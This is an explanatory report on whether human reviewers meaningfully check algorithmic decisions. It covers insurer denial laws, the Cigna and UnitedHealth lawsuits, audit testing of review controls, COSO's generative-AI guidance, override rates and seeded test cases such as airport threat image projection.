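To avoid paying for care that patients don't need, insurers review doctors' requests, a practice the National Law Review calls utilization management. Prior authorisation is the review before treatment, but an insurer can also review the bill afterwards. The usual test is medical necessity, which roughly means that the patient needs the service for diagnosis or treatment and that it meets accepted medical standards. Each insurer's coverage policies add detail, such as how much physiotherapy a patient should try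 before a spinal scan.

The reviewer rules generally cover only denials on these medical grounds. An insurer can usually refuse a claim without a clinician if the plan excludes the service or the form contains an error. One of the patients suing Cigna had a claim refused because the procedure code was "missing or invalid". Whether a clinician sees a denial can therefore depend on how the insurer classifies it. In the earlier example, software found no record of a patient's physiotherapy because it had failed to read a scanned letter. A clerk may send that request back if the insurer treats it as incomplete, but a clinician has to review the denial if the insurer treats the coverage criteria as unmet.

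The rules for approving care are less strict. California, for example, lets any of the insurer's staff approve a request. A wrong approval costs the insurer money but doesn't keep the patient from getting treatment, as a wrong denial can.

### The Medicare Advantage rule

Before a Medicare Advantage insurer denies care on medical grounds, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision, under the federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*. The reviewer must have a "current and unrestricted license" and know Medicare's coverage criteria. In 2023 CMS, the Medicare agency, tightened the rule to require expertise in a field appropriate to the service, though not necessarily the same specialty as the requesting doctor. If the patient appeals, a physician who was not involved in the denial must decide.

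When CMS issued the 2023 rule, it also said that insurers must judge medical necessity from the specific patient's circumstances, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Use of AI and More*. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, reports that a February 2024 CMS memo allows insurers to use algorithms to assist with decisions. But under the memo, an algorithm does not comply if it bases coverage on data about many other patients and ignores the patient's records and the treating doctor's advice.

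One of the memo's examples is software that predicts how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility. The insurer may use the prediction but cannot end coverage because of it alone. Neither the rule nor the memo specifies how long a clinician must spend on a file or how the insurer should prove that the clinician read it.

### California's SB 1120

California already allowed only licensed professionals "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" to deny care on medical grounds. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) added rules for software, which took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. A tool may not deny, delay or change care on medical grounds. It must consider the patient's own clinical information, where applicable, and may not rely solely on data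 about a group.

SB 1120 also requires the professional to decide by "reviewing and considering" the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A licensed doctor who ignores all of these breaks the law. However, the statute does not define competence or require the reviewer to share the requesting doctor's specialty.

When an insurer denies a request, it must give the requesting doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor who asked for the spine scan could call that person and ask whether they had seen the physiotherapist's letter. State regulators can inspect the software, and the insurer must periodically review its accuracy. Insurers must also assess their general compliance with the section, but they have no corresponding duty to test whether reviewers notice the software's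 mistakes.

### Arizona, Texas, Maryland and Nebraska

Several states passed related laws in 2025, some of which took effect in 2026. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical denial individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. These requirements address the risk that even a licensed doctor may defer to the software or to a manager.

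Texas chose a stricter rule for software in SB 815, under which an automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly". It is unclear whether the system has partly made the decision when a physician reads its recommendation and agrees. If it has, insurers could hardly use such recommendations at all. Nebraska's LB 77 is weaker because it only prevents AI from being the sole basis for a medical denial. An insurer might argue that a doctor's signature is a sufficient second basis.

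Maryland's HB 820 is closer to California's law. It prohibits software from denying care and requires the use of individual clinical information. Maryland's older rules also require reviewers to have a matching specialty, which California does not.

| Rule | Licence | Matching specialty | Examination or independent judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Yes | No, but relevant expertise | Decision must rest on the individual patient's circumstances |
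| California, SB 1120 | Yes | No, but competence in the clinical issues | Reviewer must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's circumstances |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | Yes, for the medical director | No | Individual review and independent medical judgment |
| Texas, SB 815 | Under older law, a Texas-licensed physician directs the review | Not in this law | Software may not make the denial, even partly |
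| Maryland, HB 820 | Yes, under older law | Yes, under older law | Software may not replace the professional's role |

A matching specialty helps most when the decision needs clinical judgment. A spine surgeon may recognise symptoms that justify a scan without trying physiotherapy first, while a dermatologist could miss them. Specialty matters less when the only problem is an unread letter, because either doctor would find it by opening the file.

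### Federal limits on state law

State laws do not protect every patient. Many large employers pay their employees' medical costs themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits, largely exempts these self-funded plans from state insurance law. Federal law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, so a Californian in such a plan relies on the Medicare rule rather than SB 1120.

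State law is more likely to apply to employer plans that buy insurance. ERISA exempts state laws that regulate insurance from preemption, and a federal judge in the Cigna case found in March 2025 that California's reviewer requirement qualifies for this exemption. The requirement changes the bargain between insurer and customer because Californians cannot buy a cheaper policy that lets someone without a licence make medical denials.

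In 2025, federal officials began a broader attempt to override state AI laws. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and directed agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states with such laws. The order cannot repeal a statute by itself. Even if a court struck down SB 1120's provisions on software, California's older rule on who may deny care would probably survive, because it does not mention AI.

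### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The WISeR Medicare pilot requires a licensed clinician to review every denial that its contractors' software recommends. CMS also asked the contractors to have clinicians with relevant expertise, but did not require a matching specialty.

The contractors earn a share of the savings from their reviews. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that, as a safeguard, a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. This safeguard is limited because a doctor can resubmit a refused request but can appeal only after treating the patient and having the bill refused. If the patient gives up on the treatment, there is no bill to appeal.

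*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that federal officials say the pilot can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients complain of red tape. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) criticises the pilot but also explains the case for it, which is that traditional Medicare pays for each service and so can encourage doctors to order too many.

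The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says that about 1,000 pages of these records show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm. Hanson describes further records, including letters from January to March 2026 in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors over backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The records suggest problems, but they do not show how closely the clinicians read the files.

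### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks bills after treatment. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary under its policy. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, who signs the denial.

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A doctor who signed off a batch of 500 claims in ten minutes would average the same time per claim.

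Patients sued that July. They allege that doctors rejected claims in batches without opening patient files, although the patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide on medical necessity. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which lawyers for both sides summarise their cases, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that PxDx was designed to speed up approvals. It also says that the directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

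The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also finds that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. Because the judge had to assume on a motion to dismiss that the patients' allegations were true, the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

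Cigna won other parts of the ruling. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients could not pursue the claims about PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that the system had not reviewed their bills.

The dispute is about whether Cigna's reviewers, who were doctors, examined individual claims. An inspector who checked only their credentials would find them qualified, even if every allegation is true. California requires reviewers to be clinically competent as well as licensed, but meeting both requirements doesn't show that a doctor examined a particular claim.

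More time would not necessarily have helped either, because a reviewer who sees only a procedure code and a diagnosis code that do not match will learn little more in ten minutes than at a glance. The reason for an unusual test is probably in the patient's medical record. Cigna can reasonably argue that simple mismatches need little medical thought, and that a doctor can supply the missing facts on appeal. If so, the first review involves hardly any medical judgment, whoever does it.

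The case is still undecided. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the parties' proposed timetable, arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action on behalf of all affected patients would continue until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

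### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict, the software in the UnitedHealth case, estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought, built it from records of about six million patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, describes Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

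His estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. UnitedHealth calls the idea that the software makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise." In February 2025 the judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide.

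Internal documents described by Potter show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the software's projection. Staff who missed it risked discipline. A clinician working under such a target might read the whole file, conclude that the patient needs another two weeks, and still have a reason to end coverage on the predicted day. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment addresses this pressure more directly than a rule that reviewers must hold a licence or read the file.

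The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has since allowed the patients to look for evidence of such pressure. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records on the pay, evaluation and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who recommend care. The company must also produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, but it does not have to hand over the source code.

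No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until December 31, 2026 to request a class action and schedules the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

### The Senate's figures

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on Medicare Advantage insurers. The report found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The Minnesota court cited this increase when it ordered UnitedHealth to produce older documents.

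The increase fits the patients' account but does not show that nH Predict caused it. UnitedHealthcare could have changed its policies or its staff's instructions in those years, and the first year of the pandemic may be an unusual starting point. The figures also do not show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

### How many patients appeal

Patients challenge few denials. KFF's 2024 figures for Medicare Advantage, given earlier, imply that appeals fully or partly reversed only about 93 of every 1,000 denials. The year before was similar. Potter reports that about 12% of the 3.2 million denials in 2023 were appealed, and that more than 80% of those appeals led to reversals.

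The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges a much lower appeal rate of about 0.2% for denials involving nH Predict, with roughly 90% of appeals succeeding. The 90% figure covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it is not the software's error rate, although people often repeat it as one. If both figures are right, patients appealed about 20 of every 10,000 denials and won about 18 of those appeals.

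Patients recovering in a nursing facility may be less able to appeal than most patients, and the bills for continued care start as soon as coverage ends. Unless they or their families appeal, probably no clinician at the insurer after the first reviewer will have a chance to notice a mistake.

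## How do auditors test whether a review works?

Cigna and its patients disagree about whether doctors examined the claims they signed. Financial auditors face a similar question every year and have the most detailed methods for answering it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the managers of an American listed company must assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Many of these controls are review controls, in which a manager looks over figures that a colleague or a computer system produced.

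### What a signature proves

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for these audits and inspects them. In 46 of the 309 audits in its report on the 2010 inspections, the audit firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. In 39 of those 46, the firm also had too little evidence for its opinion on the accounts. One frequent fault was poor testing of managers' reviews, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013).

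The PCAOB's staff warned auditors that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective. A signature doesn't show how long the manager spent on the review, what they looked at, what they would have considered unusual enough to investigate, or how they followed up on anything unusual.

Auditors cannot conclude from correct accounts that a review works, because the figures may have been right before anyone reviewed them. Similarly, when a loan officer checks an accurate scoring model, the bank's results could look much the same for months whether or not the officer reads the files.

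The alert only explains existing requirements. It cites Auditing Standard No. 5, now numbered AS 2201. The current text of the PCAOB's *AS 2201* still contains the requirements on testing controls. Amendments that take effect on December 15, 2026 change only a paragraph on planning the audit and add paragraph .99. They accompany QC 1000, a standard on audit firms' own quality control. *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026) reported in August that QC 1000's December date still applied.

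### Could the review find an error?

Auditors test a review's design effectiveness by asking whether it would catch a material misstatement if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. A misstatement is material if it is big enough to matter to investors.

Whether a review works depends largely on its precision, which is roughly the size of the smallest error it can detect. Suppose a company has four branches, each with a wage budget of $500,000 a month, and one branch records $560,000 because a clerk entered a batch of payments twice. A manager who investigates any branch more than 5% over budget will check this one, which is 12% over. A manager who applies the same threshold to the company's total will not investigate, because $2.06 million is only 3% over the $2 million budget. If $60,000 of wages is also missing from another branch's records, the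 total will match the budget exactly.

The level of detail and the threshold are two of the six factors that the PCAOB's staff associate with precision. The others are the review's purpose, its regularity, how directly it addresses the possible error, and how predictable the figures are. A review meant to find errors is more precise than one that only explains differences. A review is also less precise if it addresses the possible error only indirectly. Checking that the accounts record customers' debts at the right amount, for example, may not reveal that some customers will never pay. A budget is a good benchmark for wages, which are fairly predictable, but a poor one for the cost of lawsuits.

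Precision is itself one of six matters that auditors generally examine in the design of a review:

- whether the review addresses the particular error that could occur
- how precise it is
- the steps for finding, investigating and resolving significant differences
- who carries it out, and that person's competence and authority
- whether it takes place often enough to stop errors before they have a material effect
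- the information the reviewer uses.

Only the fourth concerns the person. A well-trained reviewer with a summary that hides the errors will still miss them.

### Did a capable person carry it out?

Auditors then test operating effectiveness by determining whether the review takes place as designed and whether the person doing it has the necessary authority and competence. The PCAOB ranks the test methods by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor repeats the work. Asking staff is not enough on its own to conclude that a control is effective.

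Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher, for instance because the review is complex, relies heavily on judgment or is done by someone new. They can still consider a control effective if it occasionally lapses.

The PCAOB's 2013 alert gives an example of a company with four similar branches. Each month, each branch's controller (its senior accountant) compares expenses such as salaries and utilities with last year's figures and the forecast. The controller investigates differences above a threshold set by the chief financial officer, then discusses the results with the officer, and together they decide whether to correct the accounts. The auditor considers this a higher-risk control because it covers several large accounts.

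The auditor first checks the design of the review, including whether the forecasts are a sensible basis for comparison and whether the threshold is low enough. For a selection of reviews, the auditor then gets the information the controller used, finds out how the controller investigated the differences, and repeats the analysis. Suppose the auditor finds seven differences above the threshold in one branch's March figures, but the controller's notes mention only five. The other two may be harmless, but the controller either missed them or didn't record them. The auditor also sits in on some meetings with the finance chief, or reads summaries of them, and checks that any necessary corrections followed.

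Re-performance is hard to pass on good paperwork alone. A controller can describe a thorough procedure, work carefully while the auditor watches and keep tidy notes, but will struggle to explain having missed differences that the auditor found.

The example is weakest on how to judge reviewers' competence. The auditor judges the controllers and the finance chief partly from knowing them and from "experience with them in current and prior audits". After several years, an auditor probably knows whether a controller understands depreciation, but nobody else can easily check that impression, and a new auditor starts without one. AS 2201 prescribes no qualification or exam for people who carry out reviews. Re-performance provides some evidence of competence, because a controller whose results repeatedly match the auditor's has shown some skill, provided the selected months contained something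 to find.

If a reviewer is not competent, the company has a control deficiency even when its accounts are correct. The severity depends on how likely the control is to miss an error and how large that error could be, not on whether one has occurred. The most serious deficiencies are called material weaknesses, and a company with even one cannot call its controls effective. By the same principle, a bank would not wait for a wrongly refused applicant to complain before deciding that its loan officers needed better training.

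### The report the reviewer uses

A branch controller works from a report that the accounting system produces. Inspectors found audit firms that had tested a review but not the report behind it. For example, firms had not checked the logic of the query that selected the data. Suppose a query written two years ago leaves out every account opened since. The controller could investigate every difference in the report, and the auditor could repeat the analysis from the same report and agree with every conclusion, but neither would notice an error in the missing accounts. Auditors must therefore test both the review and the controls that keep the report complete and accurate.

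If the loan officer's screen showed only the score, an auditor who repeated the review from that screen would also fail to notice that the card limit was missing.

AI outputs make this test harder. Conventional software produces the same report from the same data, so once auditors have tested it, they can concentrate on whether anyone has changed it. AS 2201 therefore treats automated controls as generally less risky than those that depend on an individual, if the company's general IT controls work. A generative model may summarise the same credit file differently on two occasions, and its vendor may update it in between. The auditor may therefore be unable to recreate the summary the officer saw, so the bank needs to have kept it. The auditor must also compare the summary with the original file, because omissions aren't apparent from a fluent summary alone.

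The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, published a practice aid on AI for auditors in October 2026. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the aid covers how the difference between AI and standard automation may affect an auditor's risk assessment. The AICPA also advises auditors to establish early how far a company's financial reporting relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business. A bank's scoring model might count as indirect reliance because it influences which loans appear in the accounts.

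Managers may not know that they are reviewing an AI output. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026), a policy organisation for American auditors, warns of "invisible AI" in everyday accounting systems. A controller who thinks a figure came from a fixed formula has no reason to change how they check it.

### What companies say about the cost

Many companies think auditors now ask for too much proof. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) reports on 32 interviews about reviews that depend heavily on judgment, such as checks on estimated asset values. Twenty-four interviews were with accounting staff at eight listed companies, and eight were with the companies' auditors.

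Most interviewees believed the Sarbanes-Oxley rules had improved financial reporting, but the companies' staff complained that they had to document more each year with little further benefit. Some thought auditors wanted a record of every detail of the data, the discussions and the reviewer's reasoning. Because the judgments were subjective, more documentation led to more questions, which required more documentation.

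They mostly blamed the PCAOB's inspections. In their view, inspectors' expectations kept changing while the written standards stayed the same, and companies learned of the changes only through their auditors. Smaller companies and those that had only recently begun getting an auditor's opinion on their controls were the most frustrated.

The sample is small, and the researchers did not interview any inspectors, who might have said that the extra records exposed weak reviews. Organisations linked to auditors and finance executives supported the study. Still, the complaint is plausible. Loan officers who had to write a page about every refusal would have less time to read credit reports, and would probably start copying the same page from file to file.

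Re-performance, in which the auditor repeats the review, can somewhat reduce how much reviewers must document. The auditor needs the information the reviewer saw, the conclusion and the main reasons, but not a full account of the reviewer's thinking. On subjective questions, though, the auditor will sometimes reach a different conclusion, and the company will then want a fuller record to defend its own.

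### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO, a committee of five American accounting and auditing bodies, publishes the framework that most listed companies in the United States use to assess their controls. Auditors must use the same framework as the company. COSO's non-binding guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (February 2026), applies the framework to generative AI.

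COSO recommends treating AI outputs "as claims requiring validation, rather than as facts to accept by default". A reviewer who follows this advice needs a reason to accept an output, whereas automation bias leads people to accept it unless they find a reason to reject it. The amount of human checking should depend on the risk and can range from repeating all of the AI's work to checking a sample of exceptions.

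COSO calls the competence and independence of reviewers critical for forecasts and other outputs that involve judgment. It wants qualified people to approve any such output that is material, and it wants companies to record contrary information when reviewers disagree. This resembles the effective challenge that American bank supervisors expect of model validators, except that COSO's guidance applies to people who check individual outputs. COSO does not specify how a company should establish that someone is qualified.

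Companies should also separate the people who configure an AI system from those who review or approve its outputs. Otherwise, an employee who wanted a particular forecast could keep rewording the prompt until the system produced it, and then approve the result.

In one of COSO's case examples, an accounting team uses generative AI to record expenses before the invoices arrive. A supplier switches from monthly to quarterly billing, and the AI stops recording the monthly cost. The team notices the gap in its month-end variance analysis, which could reveal it because the analysis did not depend on the AI recognising the billing change. The team then adds alerts for changed billing patterns and has a controller review the AI's logic every month.

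COSO also distinguishes between reliance and non-reliance on AI. A company relies on AI when it uses the system's output as part of its evidence that a control works. In COSO's example of reliance, AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves them after looking only at the AI's output. The company must then document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose any samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence of how the control worked. In the example of non-reliance, AI suggests the matches, but the person responsible repeats the matching for all or some of the entries and then documents the review. COSO then allows less extensive evidence about the AI.

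A person gives approval in both examples, so whether the company is relying on the AI depends on what that person consults. By analogy, a loan officer who confirms forty refusals from a list of scores is relying on the model, while one who works through the credit reports is not. The distinction is less convincing when an employee checks only a sample. If AI matches 10,000 entries and an employee repeats 100 of the matches, the company still depends on the AI for the other 9,900, yet COSO's example would count this as non-reliance.

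COSO's guidance partly answers the companies' complaints about documentation by describing its goal as "traceability, not paperwork". But one of its suggested measures is the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off, which reveals little about the quality of the reviews. *AI for ICFR*, an April 2026 analysis by the accounting firm Crowe, similarly lists sign-off, re-performance or documented corroboration as evidence of human review, though these are far from equivalent in the PCAOB's ranking.

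FEI, an association of finance executives, published its own framework in June 2026, which concentrates on testing an AI system's results because companies often cannot inspect how the system reached them. One of its four approaches is human review, and another compares the AI's outputs with known correct answers. FEI proposes this comparison for testing the AI, but a company could also use the same cases to test its reviewers.

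### What the PCAOB, the UK and internal auditors add

CalCPA, California's society of accountants, pointed out in 2026 that existing standards still largely govern AI in American audits. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) reports that the audit firms and companies its staff asked about generative AI considered human review of the output essential. Some of the audit firms also expected supervisors to check AI-assisted work as diligently as any other work, but the staff did not test whether supervisors do.

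In November 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho said the regulator had fallen behind on AI and that audit firms needed clear guidance on model validation, documentation and quality control, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). King & Spalding reports that Ho and then acting chair George Botic also called for a "human-in-the-lead" model, and that Botic warned AI may erode auditors' scepticism if it influences their judgment without strong governance. An auditor who uses AI to re-perform a review could therefore make the same mistake as the reviewer.

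British auditors do not have to give a separate opinion on a listed company's controls. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, the UK Corporate Governance Code requires boards to declare whether their material controls were effective, or explain why they have not. When British auditors test a control, they must find out how the company applied it, how consistently, and "by whom or by what means". The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, published guidance on AI in 2025, but it is about the tools auditors themselves use.

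Internal auditors are freer to look beyond the accounts. The Institute of Internal Auditors, one of COSO's five sponsors, requires them to gather enough evidence for a competent person to repeat their work and reach the same conclusions. This standard applies to the auditor's own work, but a bank could reasonably apply it to its loan officers' files too.

### Auditing a bank's review of refused loans

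No auditing standard cited here requires auditors to test a bank's review of recommended refusals in this way. AS 2201 concerns errors in the accounts, and wrongly refusing a loan rarely causes one. What follows extends financial audit practice by analogy. The bank's internal auditors could carry out the test, and a regulator could ask to see the results.

The auditor first needs to know which errors the review is supposed to catch. In the earlier example, one would be a score that is too low because another lender has left out a card limit. If the bank has defined the officer's task only as "review the recommendation", the auditor has already found a weakness in the design. The auditor would then want these documents:

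- the review procedure, including what an officer must read and when to ask the applicant for more information
- each officer's lending authority and training on the model
- the model's validation report, with its known weaknesses
- the rules that decide which applications reach an officer and what appears on the screen
- the officers' workloads, targets and bonus terms
- for each selected refusal, the credit report, the model's output as the officer saw it, a log of what the officer opened, and the reasons for the decision.

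The auditor would interview officers, asking them to explain how the model treats missing information and to talk through a recent refusal. The auditor would interview their managers separately about how many files they expect an officer to finish in a day and how they react to overrides. The auditor should also ask the validators whether officers ever report faults in the model. Interviews are weak evidence, but they help the auditor choose which cases to re-perform.

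An experienced lender should decide each of those cases from the original credit report before seeing the score or the officer's conclusion, because either could influence the result. The selection should cover every officer, busy and quiet days, files with missing data, and some overrides. Checking a few automatic refusals of applicants who scored below 660 would show whether the bank is sending officers the right cases, but not how well the officers work.

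The sample also has to be large enough. If officers overlook an important fact in 5% of refusals, a random sample of 25 refusals has about a 28% chance of containing none of those cases. With a sample of 60, the chance falls to about 5%.

Suppose the selected refusals include that of the applicant who scored 672. If the officer confirmed it in a batch, the auditor will see in the log that nobody opened the credit report. If the officer read the whole report but overlooked the missing limit, the documents will look excellent, and the auditor will find the mistake only by reworking the case.

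Credit decisions are harder to re-perform than expense reviews. An auditor can check what a branch paid in wages against payroll records, but nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The auditor should therefore count missed facts, such as the card limit, separately from differences of opinion, such as whether the applicant's existing repayments are too high. An officer who misses facts needs better training or more time, while frequent differences of opinion may mean the bank's lending policy is unclear.

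A financial auditor who has never made a loan may spot an empty field but miss subtler problems. Staff from the bank's independent credit risk review would be better suited. Under AS 2201, auditors should not use the work of anyone with little objectivity, however competent. By that standard, the head of lending's deputy would be a poor choice to repeat the officers' decisions.

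## What do override rates, review times and test cases show about reviewers?

An auditor who reworks a loan officer's files can find what the officer missed, but the work is slow and covers few cases. Other figures are easier to get, and firms' software already collects many of them, such as how often reviewers change its outputs and how long reviews take. These figures are useful, but most do not measure whether reviewers find errors.

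### The override rate

The analysis of why and how often reviewers accept or reject outputs is a key part of risk monitoring, according to the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, treats the number of rejections as a starting point for further investigation. The number cannot settle the matter because it combines corrections of wrong outputs with mistaken changes to correct ones:

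override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the system's error rate, d is the detection rate, and f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. The formula assumes that reviewers change every output they recognise as wrong, which is not always true. Polish employment advisers were warned in a handbook that the system recorded every change, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority reports that they rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment.

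Suppose two teams each review 1,000 of a system's outputs, and 50 outputs in each set are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (d) | 60% | 10% |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed (f) | 1% | 3.6% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 30 | 5 |
| Correct outputs changed | about 10 | about 34 |
| Override rate | about 4% | about 4% |
| Wrong outputs missed | 20 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions after review | about 30 | about 79 |

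A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell the teams apart. Yet Team A reduces the number of wrong decisions from 50 to about 30, while Team B increases it to about 79. If all errors are equally serious, the firm would be better off without Team B. A target for the override rate would not help, because reviewers could meet it by changing outputs at random.

A very low override rate is more informative because it limits the share of errors that reviewers can have caught. That share cannot exceed the override rate divided by the machine's error rate. If reviewers change 1% of outputs when 5% are wrong, they have caught at most a fifth of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) says that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing".

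Override rates are hard to interpret without the system's error rate, which firms often don't know. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers could have caught every error if VioGén was wrong in 5% of cases, but at most a quarter of the errors if it was wrong in 20%.

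An average override rate can also hide which cases get a real review. In the ICO's recruitment inquiry, for example, hiring managers often gave low scorers little attention. A firm should therefore calculate override rates separately for each kind of recommendation. It should also check cases where reviewers agreed with the system, because these include all the errors reviewers missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements and requiring reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree.

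### Seeded cases

A firm can measure reviewers' detection rate directly with seeded cases, which contain a known error. For example, a bank could copy an old application, delete the credit card limit, rescore it with the model and put it in a loan officer's queue. If officers correct 12 of 20 such files, their detection rate for this kind of error is about 60%.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests regular "mystery-shopping", in which the firm introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers notice. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, lists a similar exercise as an option. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives the error detection rate as an example of a performance indicator. Neither the ICO nor the EDPS sets a pass mark or a minimum number of test cases.

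The number of seeded errors matters because reviewers can do well on a short test by luck. If they miss a share m of errors, their chance of finding all n seeded errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper limit on the miss rate of reviewers who find every error. The limit is about 5% for reviewers who find all of 60 seeded errors and about 26% for those who find all of ten (3/n is slightly too high for small tests). Missing one error in 60 raises the limit to about 8%.

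These limits apply only to errors like the seeded ones. Officers who spot every missing card limit may still overlook a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name.

The test must also include correct outputs, because an officer who rejects everything will find every seeded error. *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* describes a study that tested doctors on nine cancers an emergency department had missed. The researchers added nine comparable patients without cancer so that the doctors could not assume every case was positive.

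### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used seeded cases on a large scale for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer reports it. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, cites a 1964 discussion of it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

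In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. With about 100 images per screener, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences in skill and the rest was chance. The researchers consider this enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 80% if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80% took 214 images on average.

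The number of images needed rose as average scores increased over time, because a test that nearly everyone passes cannot distinguish good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easy images if the average score approaches 90%.

They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on projected images were more likely to find the real items. However, screeners found only 79% of the real items, fewer than their scores on projected images would suggest. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners, or one year with another, than for estimating how many real threats get through.

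These screeners searched the images themselves, on machines without automated explosives detection, so the results do not show how well people check a computer's recommendation. A US test plan by Maguire and Dunn is more relevant because it set out to evaluate projected images for screeners who had to decide whether bags that had triggered an automatic alarm were dangerous. A bank could copy the method, but would have to test its own officers to learn how good they are.

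### Realism and reviewers who expect a test

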